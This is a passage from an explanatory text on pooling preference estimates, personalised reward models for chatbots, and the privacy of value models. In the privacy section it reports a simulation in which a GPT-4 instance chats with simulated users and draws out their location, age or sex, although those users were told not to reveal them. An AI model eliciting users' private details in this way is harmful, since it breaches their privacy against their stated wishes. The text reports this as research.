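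Most people gain from shrinkage. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports that, in experiments comparing several versions of a product, shrinkage made the estimates more accurate for 85 to 90 per cent of versions and helped with as few as three versions. Hull and Kolesár applied it to estimates of how much schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, raise test scores. They calculate that it reduced the average squared error by 24 per cent for elementary schools and 55 per cent for middle schools.

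The baseball player Roberto Clemente is the best-known example of someone for whom shrinkage worked poorly. After 45 turns at bat in one season, he had a batting average of 0.400, the highest of 18 players in a statistical example. Shrinkage improved the predictions for the 18 players overall but predicted only 0.290 for Clemente, who finished on 0.346. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) calls this a very poor prediction and recounts how the statistician Bradley Efron named it the "Clemente problem". But Clemente's early average was off by 0.054 and the shrunk estimate by 0.056, so ignoring the other players would have been hardly any better in this case.

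### Minority groups under partial pooling

Unlike scattered unusual individuals, the members of a minority group are all far from the mean in the same direction. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of customers would pay 30 euros to save an hour and 20 per cent would pay 70, so the mean is 38 and the standard deviation is 16. If each customer gives four answers with a noise level of 20 euros, the expected squared error without pooling is 100 for everyone. Shrinkage towards the overall mean lowers the average error to 72, but it does this by lowering the majority's error to 57 while raising the minority's to 133.

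The size of the minority matters. Suppose a minority makes up a share q of the population, its typical value is a distance d from the majority's, and people within each group vary around their group's value with variance w. Substituting these into the condition above shows that shrinkage hurts a typical member of the minority if

(1 − q)(1 − 3q)d² > 2w + σ²/n

The left side is positive only if q is below one third. A larger minority moves the mean closer to its own values and widens the estimated spread of the population, and both effects reduce the error that pooling introduces for its typical members. A small minority has little influence on either, so pooling makes the estimates for its typical members less accurate whenever its values are far enough from the majority's.

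Short histories can add to the problem. Hull and Kolesár prove that shrinkage always reduces the average error if unusual cases are measured no more noisily than ordinary ones. But if the ticket site serves people with unusual needs badly, they may buy fewer tickets there, which would make their estimates noisier and cause the formula to pull them hardest. In the Charlotte middle schools, the estimates for low-performing schools were also noisier, but shrinkage still reduced the total error a great deal because it corrected a few very noisy estimates.

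### How large the gaps are in practice

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately reward models predict the choices of users with common and uncommon preferences. In its version of the Personal-LLM dataset, the minority is the 15 per cent of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In its version of the DSP dataset, three minority types each make up 5 per cent of users, and two majority types make up 25 and 60 per cent. The table gives the accuracy for each group.

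| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all users | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| More weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
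| Model specialised on the minority | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

On DSP, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices much less accurately than chance, because it applied the majority's preferences to people who often wanted the opposite. Personalisation did not reliably help. VPL, the encoder method described earlier, and GPO, which uses meta-learning, both did worse than the pooled model for the minority on Personal-LLM. P-RLHF, which learns a separate set of numbers for each user, did much better, but on Personal-LLM its accuracy was still 19 points lower for the minority than for the majority. The researchers constructed these groups to make the imbalance visible, so the results do not show how large the gap is for real minorities.

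Evidence from human raters is less direct. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three models on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that several people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Each model was about 69 per cent accurate overall. The one that learned a separate output for each rater was right on 82.6 per cent of the posts that raters agreed about but only 54.5 per cent of those they disputed. This 28-point gap was larger than the other two models' gaps. Lower accuracy on disputed posts is partly unavoidable, since no single label can match everyone. But all three models, including the one with separate outputs, also scored only about 0.3 on the paper's measure of alignment with minority raters.

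*P-GenRM* (2026) found almost no gap in accuracy between small and large groups of users. It sorted users of PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, into groups with 18 to 930 examples each. Accuracy was 65.2 per cent when every group counted equally and 65.3 per cent when every example did. However, the method itself formed the groups, so someone with rare values might have been put in a large group that fitted them badly, and this comparison would not reveal it.

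Some measured gaps come from how researchers collected the data. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared language models' ratings with those of different demographic groups. Some groups had five raters for an item and others had only one, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of five. When the researchers kept one random rating per group, the gaps shrank substantially for models without instruction training, and a few reversed. For models with instruction training, the gaps between racial groups also shrank but remained.

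### How much disagreement is noise

If people disagree only because they choose carelessly, pooling removes errors and nobody loses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same chatbot answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone's preference was slight.

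The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and labelled the causes, which could overlap. Answer length played a part in 38 to 44 per cent of them, and an unclear request in 20 to 22 per cent. Factual or other errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed, contributed to 14 to 24 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore real, although a dispute about what a request meant is not a difference in values. Standard reward models treated it all as noise, favouring one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every rater's choice instead of a majority vote.

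Noise also varies from person to person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's answers varied on questions with the same theme. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but they did not divide into reliable and unreliable groups, so a company cannot remove the noise by dismissing a few bad raters. Partial pooling can account for these differences by giving less weight to inconsistent people's own answers. But when each person has made only a few choices, a careless rater and a rater with unusual values can look the same.

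### Changing the population model

The simplest change is to replace the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails. Under the normal distribution, the customer whose four answers averaged 100 euros got an estimate of 65. A double exponential distribution with the same spread has more people at the extremes, and it gives an estimate of 86, because in this example pooling can never move an estimate more than about 14 euros from the customer's own average.

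Assuming a heavy-tailed population distribution weakens the pull toward the average for people whose own answers clearly set them apart. It helps much less when someone has only a short record of choices between two options, because six identical choices, for example, fit both a moderate preference and an extreme one. If preferences in the population are normally distributed, the heavier tails make estimates slightly less accurate on average.

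The site could instead pull each person's estimate towards the mean of their own group. This would solve the problem for the customers who would pay 70 euros, if the site knew who they were, but it would create new outliers within each group. Business customers would pay 36 euros on average, compared with 30 for all customers. A business customer who would pay 15 euros is 15 euros from the overall mean, close enough for shrinkage to help her. But she is 21 euros from the business mean, and shrinkage within that group hurts anyone more than 16.6 euros away, so she would be better off with no pooling. An inaccurate group mean, such as a language model's stereotype, would hurt even more people.

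### Giving the minority more weight

In the 70/30 example, counting each choice by the smaller group 1.2 times is enough to put B ahead. But the right weight depends on how strongly each group feels about the particular pair, and the company would have to know that already. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, giving minority data extra weight raised accuracy on DSP by 3 points for the minority and lowered it by 2 for the majority, compared with P-RLHF. On Personal-LLM, accuracy rose for both groups.

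PAFO, their own method, first trains a specialised model for each group and then trains a single model to imitate whichever specialised model suits each user. It needs group labels only during training. It improved accuracy for both groups on both datasets, but the minority gained only about a third as much as it did from a specialised model. It also can't help a minority that nobody identified before training.

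A company could instead choose the option that is best for the worst-off group. This requires comparing how well off the groups are, but the zero point of each group's value model is arbitrary. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 3. The worst-off group gets 0 either way. Adding 1 to both of a group's scores changes none of its choices, but it does change which option is best for the worst-off group. If the 1 is added to the minority's scores, A is better, and if it is added to the majority's, B is better.

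Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' values avoids this problem. They recommend the plain average but add that the choice is a matter of policy, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Their proof lets each group's zero point vary but not its unit, so the average still depends on the groups' units being comparable.

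Training the model to minimise the worst group's prediction error avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero point, because predictions do not depend on where zero is set. But the group with the largest error may simply be the least consistent one.

### Holding back when people disagree

A system can also try to recognise disputed cases and act more cautiously in them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The test used requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25 per cent of cases. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so in 13 per cent, and its accuracy on ordinary requests was only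 2 percentage points lower.

Judging answers by their lowest scores protects a minority that finds an answer offensive. But it would also favour the medium-length summary in the earlier example, because nobody values that summary at 0. A rule that prevents serious harm to a few people can therefore produce the same bland compromise as Borda count. Asking users what they want avoids this, although Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots score lower on common automated tests when they ask.

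Partial pooling needs a different warning sign, because the normal model's stated uncertainty about a person depends only on the number of answers and the two standard deviations, and so is the same for an outlier as for a typical customer. The site could instead check how far a customer's answers are from the model's prediction for a new customer. Four answers that average 70 euros are 2.8 standard deviations away, which is a good reason to ask more questions. Ines, who would pay 50 euros, is also worse off with shrinkage, but her answers would typically be only 1.4 standard deviations away. About 16 per cent of all customers are at least that far away, so the site would have to ask more questions of about one customer in six to catch her.

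## Whether personal terms improve predictions for real people

Keeping a system from assuming that unusual people share the majority's values helps only if the system can learn how one person differs from everyone else. Many papers report that personalised reward models predict choices better than one model for all users. But the personalised model often differs from the shared one in other ways, such as its size or training method, and those differences may explain most of the improvement.

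### Removing a person's terms or swapping them

A *personal term* is the part of a fitted model that belongs to one person and departs from what the population shares. In a model with shared features, person u's weights are

w(u) = w̄ + δ(u)

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ(u) is the personal term. If the average customer's weights are −0.05 per euro and −1.2 per hour, and Marta's are −0.05 and −1.5, her personal term is 0 for price and −0.3 for time.

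We can test whether the personal terms help by setting them all to zero and measuring how much *held-out accuracy* falls. Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's choices left out of fitting that the model predicts correctly. The rest of the model stays the same, so any fall must come from removing the personal terms.

We can also predict Marta's choices with another customer's term. If it predicts them as well as her own term does, her term contains nothing specific to her. But this comparison can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because a stranger's term may make predictions worse than having no term. A useful personal term should therefore predict her choices better than both a stranger's term and no term.

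### Two datasets of real people

Researchers often run such tests on PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots, often about questions of value, and rated the answers. The dataset links each person's ratings to their demographics, stated values and self-written instructions for a chatbot, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which recruited PRISM's participants again to test personalised fine-tuning. PRISM covers many kinds of people but averages only 5.7 conversations per person.

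Community Alignment is larger, with 233,000 comparisons from 15,000 people in five countries. Some participants compared hundreds of pairs of answers, so the dataset allows a better test of whether a long history of choices reveals individual preferences.

### What happened without the personal terms

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a model that separates w̄ from δ(u) and ran both tests. They used an existing reward model, which turns each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers called an embedding. Without changing that model, they fitted shared features and personal weights on top of it. Penalties on large weights limited how closely their model could fit chance patterns.

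For Community Alignment, the researchers used 200 English-language participants with a median of 225 comparisons each. They held out whole conversation turns so that the same answers could not appear in both the fitting and test data. The existing reward model predicted 64 per cent of held-out choices, and the new one predicted 67 per cent. Removing every personal term lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. The three-point improvement therefore came from a better estimate of what participants had in common.

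The penalty on personal terms could have made them too small to matter, but they did no better when the penalty was removed or when the test was restricted to the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own term predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested personalisation on new users, who should benefit from it most. They fitted the shared parts of the model to data from 140 people, then learned a personal term for each of 60 others from a few of that person's choices. The ± figures are standard deviations across three runs.

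| Choices from each new user | Accuracy without a personal term | Accuracy with one | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The drop after five choices is within the variation between runs, but predictions did not improve with any number of choices. A company using this model would do at least as well by treating each new user as average.

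Filling the gaps with population data would still require data from the right population. A model fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8 per cent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 per cent for the original reward model and 70.5 per cent for one fitted to Community Alignment itself. PRISM-X cites a similar finding that Reddit users prefer informal answers while PRISM participants dislike them.

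### Whether the method could have found individual preferences

A method that cannot detect individual preferences would also show no benefit from personal terms. To rule this out, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 synthetic users who liked some qualities in an answer and disliked others. In 37 per cent of pairs, two of these users preferred opposite answers. In one run, a single shared model predicted 52 per cent of their choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91 per cent. Over four runs, a user's own weights were on average 40 points more accurate than another user's.

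They also added invented preferences to PRISM's real embeddings, so that half the users favoured a certain quality and half disliked it. With only 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the added preference to 83 per cent with it. The method can therefore find a strong, simple difference between people even with as little data as PRISM has.

But even the weaker of the two planted preferences was half as large as the typical difference between two answers. Eldagla and colleagues say their tests do not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings represent differently. They tried only one reward model and two datasets, and even with synthetic users, the method matched only about half to their own preferences.

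The unchanged embeddings may be the most serious limitation. The reward model that produced them learned from pooled choices, so the embeddings may have lost qualities that some people like and others dislike. Barreto and colleagues found signs of this problem with synthetic raters, where personal weights fitted to features from a pooled reward model predicted choices no better than the pooled model itself. When they trained the features to distinguish between raters, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent after ten choices from a new rater. The planted preferences in PRISM could not reveal this weakness because the researchers added them directly to the embeddings.

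Held-out accuracy can also miss a real improvement. An hour is worth 24 euros under the average customer's weights and 30 under Marta's. Her personal term changes the predicted choice only when saving an hour costs between 24 and 30 euros. At 27 euros she buys the fast ticket 54 per cent of the time, so even a perfect term gains little accuracy. At 20 euros a perfect term would correct the predicted probability that she buys the fast ticket from 55 to 62 per cent, but accuracy would stay the same because the model predicts the fast ticket with or without the term.

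### A formatting error in earlier results

LoRe, one of the low-rank methods described earlier, had reported much better results. Eldagla and colleagues traced the difference to LoRe's published code, which stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks, and the model could identify the preferred answer by punctuation alone in both the training and test data.

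After the researchers corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, roughly the same as the reward model it started from. They also fixed a second error, in which the code used part of an internal layer instead of the reward model's scoring layer. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the formatting error had affected the published figures.

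On the Community Alignment dataset, the corrected version of LoRe largely memorised its training data. It predicted 99.5 per cent of the choices it was fitted to but only 61 per cent of new ones, three points below the original reward model's accuracy.

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several published personalisation methods on PRISM participants who were not in the training data. One model for all users correctly predicted 64.5 per cent of choices, more than any personalised method. PReF came closest at 62.7 per cent, followed by VPL at 60.3 and LoRe at 56.5. A separate small network for each person, with no pooling, did no better than guessing. They attribute earlier optimistic results partly to code that does not reproduce them and to papers that never compared their methods with a shared model.

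### Gains that other studies report

Two more recent methods predict real people's choices better than a shared model does. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports results for VRF, and *P-GenRM* describes a language model that writes a description of the user and a list of scoring criteria before it judges an answer. The table compares both with a Bradley–Terry model that is the same for everyone.

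| Method | Data | One model for all users | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRF | PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| VRF | PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| VRF | Summaries of Reddit posts | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| P-GenRM | PRISM, selected users | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM | Chatbot Arena, selected users | 67.2% | 72.7% |

VRF gained almost five points on simulated users but only about two on real ones. The Reddit summaries count as real data because Cai and colleagues say the users in that dataset are individual annotators. Simulated users are easier to predict because they follow a fixed rule, which the model may be able to represent exactly. Barreto and colleagues also simulated people with reward models, and kept only the examples on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. They conjectured that their method would have a larger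 advantage with real people, but Eldagla and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this.

VRF's gain on PRISM may not come from its personal weights. The researchers removed other parts of the method one at a time. Replacing its special training formula with the usual one lowered accuracy from 61.8 to 58.2 per cent, a drop twice as large as VRF's lead over the shared model. The formula uses the personal weights, but the researchers never tested the method with the same weights for everyone, which would have shown how much the personal weights contribute.

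VRF's probabilities were also more realistic. On PRISM, the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. Accuracy alone would not show this benefit. But VRF lowers its confidence whenever its shared features disagree, and a shared model might benefit from a similar adjustment.

P-GenRM's tests used data that other researchers had filtered to keep challenging cases from highly personalisable users, so its gains may be smaller for ordinary users. Its lead on Chatbot Arena data fell from 5.5 points to 2.3 with a larger base model, and each score had a standard error of about 1.7 points.

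P-GenRM came closer to the swap test. When it scored answers using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3 to 57.7 per cent, so its predictions depend on whose history it receives. But 57.7 per cent is below the shared model's 63.3, so the similar users' histories may have made its predictions worse. The fall therefore does not show how much the person's own history helped.

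A preliminary experiment on part of PRISM compared the same language model with and without personal information. OpenAI's o3 predicted 62.4 per cent of choices with no information about the user and 63.3 per cent with demographics. Accuracy rose to 66.2 per cent with a description inferred from past choices, the user's own instructions and their ratings of what matters in an answer. What people say about their preferences may therefore help where fitted personal terms do not. Like the earlier test of FSPO on real people, the experiment did not check how well the model predicted when given another user's information, so some of the gain could have come from information about what PRISM participants generally want.

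The largest gain came from Rezk and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries. A single model for everyone predicted 73.7 per cent of choices, while PAL, which represents each person as a blend of shared prototypes, predicted 87.0 per cent. Each training user had supplied about 2,100 comparisons, and each new user had supplied 100. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this data as simple and stylistic, and both accuracy figures are far above those in the VRF paper's version of the dataset. Personalisation may work well when tastes are narrow and people have long histories of choices, but PAL's lead is not evidence that personalisation works for a wider range of values.

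### Eight choices about screen design

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) tested how much a person's own choices improve predictions when a model already uses data on other people's preferences. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens designed by language models. Two participants chose the same screen 62 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than expected by chance.

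Their system predicts a new user's choice by finding similar pairs of screens and averaging what the other 19 people chose. It weights all 19 equally at first. After each choice the new user makes, it gives more weight to the people who would have answered the same way. It also selects the pairs that should reveal most about whom the user resembles.

With no choices from the new user, the system predicted 61.1 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 56.5 per cent for an existing model of screen quality. After eight choices, its accuracy rose to 62.1 per cent. Other people's judgements therefore accounted for almost five points of the improvement over the existing model, and the user's own choices added about one point.

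Other people's judgements could have helped even more. Based on the shares that Peng and colleagues report, predicting that each person would agree with the majority on each pair would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. That figure is slightly too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, but it suggests that a better shared model could have gained several percentage points of accuracy without using any data about the individual.

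Twelve new users then compared screens designed for them. The personalised system won 60 per cent of its comparisons, against 51 per cent for a language model that chose from the same 16 designs using the person's written description of their taste. However, the researchers did not include a version of their system without the eight choices, so its success may have come mostly from data on what the other 20 people liked.

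### How consistently people repeat their choices

No model can predict choices that people make at random, so accuracy has a ceiling well below 100 per cent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's repeated choices agreed 68 per cent of the time, which implies a ceiling of at most about 80 per cent.

The ceiling on accuracy is lower if some choices are firm and others are close to random. Suppose people always repeat their choice on 36 per cent of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Overall, they will repeat their choice on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68 per cent of pairs, and a perfect model will also predict 68 per cent of their choices. A repeat rate of 68 per cent is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68 to 80 per cent.

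The estimate of 68 per cent has a standard error of about five points, and it comes from different people and questions than PRISM or Community Alignment. But if consistency is similar in those datasets, personal terms may not be able to improve much on a shared model that predicts 67 per cent of choices.

Peng and colleagues found that participants kept 92.7 per cent of their choices when they reviewed pairs that had split the group almost evenly. This figure probably overstates their consistency because they could see their earlier answers. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people changed their answer to the least stable pair 20 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as for chatbot answers, the ceiling on prediction accuracy for that pair is between 80 and 89 per cent.

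To measure how much personal terms could improve predictions, researchers would need people to repeat comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, in the same dataset they use to test the model. The repeats would show how consistently people answer, which limits how accurate any model can be. Personal terms could add at most the difference between that limit and a shared model's accuracy, and a better shared model may close part of that gap without them.

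### Better prediction and better answers

A model that predicts someone's choices correctly may still fail to produce answers they like. Rezk and colleagues studied a method called *reward-guided decoding*, in which a personal reward model helps a language model choose each word:

score of next word = ln π(word) + λ · r(word)

Here π(word) is the probability the language model gives the word, r is the personal reward model's score, and λ sets how much that score counts. This lets a company use one language model for everyone instead of retraining it for each user. But the reward model was trained on complete answers, and here it must score unfinished ones.

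Rezk and colleagues first measured how often the combined score ranked a user's preferred answer above the rejected one. Reward models that predicted choices well did only slightly better on this measure than those that predicted them badly. The agreement between the two measures' rankings of the methods was 0.08 to 0.31 for Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 for PRISM, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated rankings.

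They then tested what the system wrote. In their dataset, Pref-LaMP, the system writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and that title can be compared with the one the researcher chose. The table shows how much the words in the two titles overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a language model with seven billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy of its reward model | Overlap with the real title |
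|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | 45.5 |
| One reward model for all users | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Random examples of the researcher's choices in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The two reward models differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. Putting examples in the prompt worked better than using either model, although it did not help the smallest language model.

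The accuracy figures in this test are a weak measure of personal taste. Each rejected title belonged to a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could often identify the right title by matching it to the abstract. The examples in the prompt may also have taught the model how titles in the field sound. The researchers did not try another person's examples, which would have helped to separate personal taste from the style of the field.

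Evaluating outputs with the same reward model that guided them can hide these failures. In the same experiment, one shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.8 per cent of the time, but the guided titles overlapped slightly less with the real titles. The language model had learned nothing new about users, and the process had selected words that the reward model scored highly.

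*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several reward models to predict people's ratings of personalised answers. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only about 0.3, and the best language-model judges did about as well. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately with each other, so the paper recommends that the user who receives an answer should ideally judge it.

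Peng and colleagues did ask the users, and their result may be more encouraging because of how their system used its predictions. It chose among finished screens, so the preference model evaluated the same kind of item it had been trained on. Rezk and colleagues rejected this approach for text because generating many complete answers takes too long. A value model may therefore be useful for choosing between finished options even if it works poorly for steering how they are written.

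### Few known attributes or open-ended text

Personal terms have helped more often when people choose between options with a few known attributes. In the Moral Machine study, individual weights improved predictions after eight answers. In the supermarket study, coupons chosen using a model with household weights earned more than coupons chosen using models based on demographics. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the personal terms because the models were otherwise similar.

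One likely reason is that structured choices give repeated evidence about the same weights. Each of Marta's purchases involves price and time, and if the prices vary, a few dozen purchases can show how she trades one against the other. Two chatbot answers may differ in length, accuracy, tone and political slant at once. The next pair may differ in other ways, so 225 comparisons can contain little evidence about any one preference.

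Designers of structured studies can also choose options that involve a real trade-off. In many pairs of chatbot answers, one is simply better, and a shared model can predict those choices. Even in Peng and colleagues' study, people agreed on 72 per cent of comparisons between screens with forms but only 54 to 57 per cent of those between media players, cameras and a few other types. Personal terms can improve predictions more where people disagree, provided the disagreement is not just noise.

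People may have stable individual tastes even when personal data adds little to predictive accuracy. Thirteen of Peng and colleagues' participants explained their choices on the most disputed pairs, and the researchers scored how often each person emphasised readability over visual polish. Scores from two halves of the design tasks had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness. Individuals tended to give similar kinds of reasons across different screens, even though eight choices had barely improved the predictions.

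None of these studies asked the same people to make both structured and open-ended choices. The supermarket households and PRISM participants differ in what they chose between, how many choices they made, and how much those choices mattered to them. A fairer comparison would give one group both kinds of task, match the number of choices, and test each model with and without its personal terms.

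## Privacy of detailed value models

Personal terms can expose private information even when they add little accuracy, because choices that show what a person values are also evidence about their health, religion or politics. A site that pools many people's records can learn which choices go with which traits, then use this to infer traits that a person never disclosed.

### How harmless choices reveal a private trait

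Suppose the ticket site surveys some of its customers about their health, and 5 per cent report a chronic digestive illness. The site can then compare how often those customers and the other respondents make certain choices.

| Choice | Customers with the illness | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Seat near the toilet | 60% | 20% |
| Refundable ticket | 70% | 35% |
| Paying extra for a direct connection | 80% | 40% |

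Marta ignored the survey, but she makes all three choices. If the choices are independent of each other both among people with the illness and among people without it, they multiply the odds that she has it by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. That raises the probability from 5 to 39 per cent.

Marta supplied none of the data that linked these choices to the illness, so her privacy depends partly on what other customers disclose. A hierarchical model makes the same kind of inference when it uses the covariance between two weights to estimate one from the other. Of the customers who choose as Marta does, 61 per cent are not ill, so a company that treated them all as ill could harm the healthy ones too.

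Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel made such inferences on a large scale in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They studied 58,466 American volunteers and the pages each had "Liked" on Facebook, including those of musicians and products. They reduced the table of users and Likes to at most 100 shared dimensions, much as a low-rank value model does. They then used each person's position on those dimensions to predict traits they already knew from profiles, photographs or surveys.

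The model distinguished African Americans from white Americans in 95 per cent of cases, gay men from straight men in 88 per cent, and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on weaker evidence from popular pages, such as Britney Spears's. Even one randomly chosen Like carried some information.

The 88 per cent figure means that if we pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model will identify which is which 88 per cent of the time. But only 4.3 per cent of the men in the study were gay according to their profiles. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off that catches half of the gay men also catches about 5 per cent of the straight men. About two thirds of the men above the cut-off would then be straight.

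Personality is harder to predict. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two meta-analyses in which the correlation between predicted and measured traits was mostly between 0.3 and 0.4, which means the predictions account for only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. They are a poor basis for judging one person, but an advertiser could still profit from being right slightly more often across millions of people.

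### What a language model can infer from text

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people whose traits they already knew, but a language model has learned many of the same connections from its training text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. Its first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time. In one example, based on a similar real comment, someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make one.

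The researchers had worked out the correct answers themselves by reading the comments, sometimes using a search engine, and kept only those they were fairly sure of. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could nearly match careful human readers at about a hundredth of the cost, but not that it could find traits such readers would miss.

Removing obvious clues only partly protected privacy. After a commercial tool deleted places, ages, organisations and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 to 55 per cent. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent for the attributes that people found easiest to infer, but only from 78 to 64 per cent for those of medium difficulty. The remaining clues were in slang and context. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that much simpler models can also infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

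A chatbot could also draw out information during a conversation. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4 chatted with others that played users and had instructions not to reveal their details. The first copy guessed the users' location, age or sex correctly 59 per cent of the time.

### Histories, personal estimates and population parameters

A leak can expose a person's raw history, the system's estimate of their values, or the parameters that describe the population.

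A record of what someone has rated or written can identify them even without their name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, recall that researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles using only a handful of films. Lermen and colleagues found that language models can do similar matching with ordinary text, linking many pseudonymous accounts to the right person with few false matches. Their test accounts were probably easier to match than most, since many owners had openly linked them to their real names.

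The personal estimate contains what the system has concluded from the history. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a chatbot's *memory*, the facts it has stored from earlier conversations, from *inference*, the conclusions it draws about things the user never stated. If the site deletes Marta's purchases but keeps its estimate that she may be ill, the more sensitive information remains.

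A company can leak an estimate about a person by using it. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) shows that language models can infer private attributes from the advertisements a person sees. The platform chose those advertisements using its profile of the person, so anyone who can see them can infer part of that profile.

Chatbots already store a good deal of this information. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from the accounts of ChatGPT users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of them without an explicit request. About half described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. Eighty-four per cent of all the memories came directly from what people had written. Seven per cent contained especially sensitive information, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was not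 to store such information unless the user asked. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on a sample.

A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found a similar amount of health information. Of the 7,051 memory logs it covers, from 766 ChatGPT users, 4.7 per cent mentioned stigmatised health conditions and 4.3 per cent mentioned symptoms.

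Population parameters estimated from a million people reveal little about any one of them, but parameters estimated from a small group can expose its members. Suppose the site publishes that 99 customers would pay an average of 30 euros to save an hour. Ines joins the group, and the average rises to 30.20 euros. Anyone can then calculate that she would pay 100 × 30.20 − 99 × 30 = 50 euros. A mixture model can also expose someone who is the only member of a type, because that type's value model is that person's own estimate.

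### Keeping the personal estimate on the user's device

*Federated learning* fits a shared model without collecting the histories in one place. The site sends the current population parameters to every customer's phone. Each phone uses them and its stored history to estimate its owner's weights, then calculates how the parameters should change to fit those weights better. It sends only that change to the site, which averages the changes from many phones, updates the parameters and starts another round.

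Hierarchical models suit this arrangement because each phone can estimate its owner's weights separately, as Gibbs sampling does for each customer. In a model with shared features, the phones help improve the features without sending their owners' weights.

However, a single phone's update can reveal what its owner chose. Suppose the shared model gives Marta a 62 per cent chance of buying the fast ticket. The update to the weight on travel time is proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 if she buys the fast ticket and to −0.62 if she buys the slow one, so the site could infer her choice from the sign alone.

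*Secure aggregation* prevents this by revealing only the total to the site. Each pair of phones shares a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The individual updates then look random, but the random numbers cancel when the site sums the updates. Secure aggregation does not protect Ines, because her value can be calculated from two correct totals.

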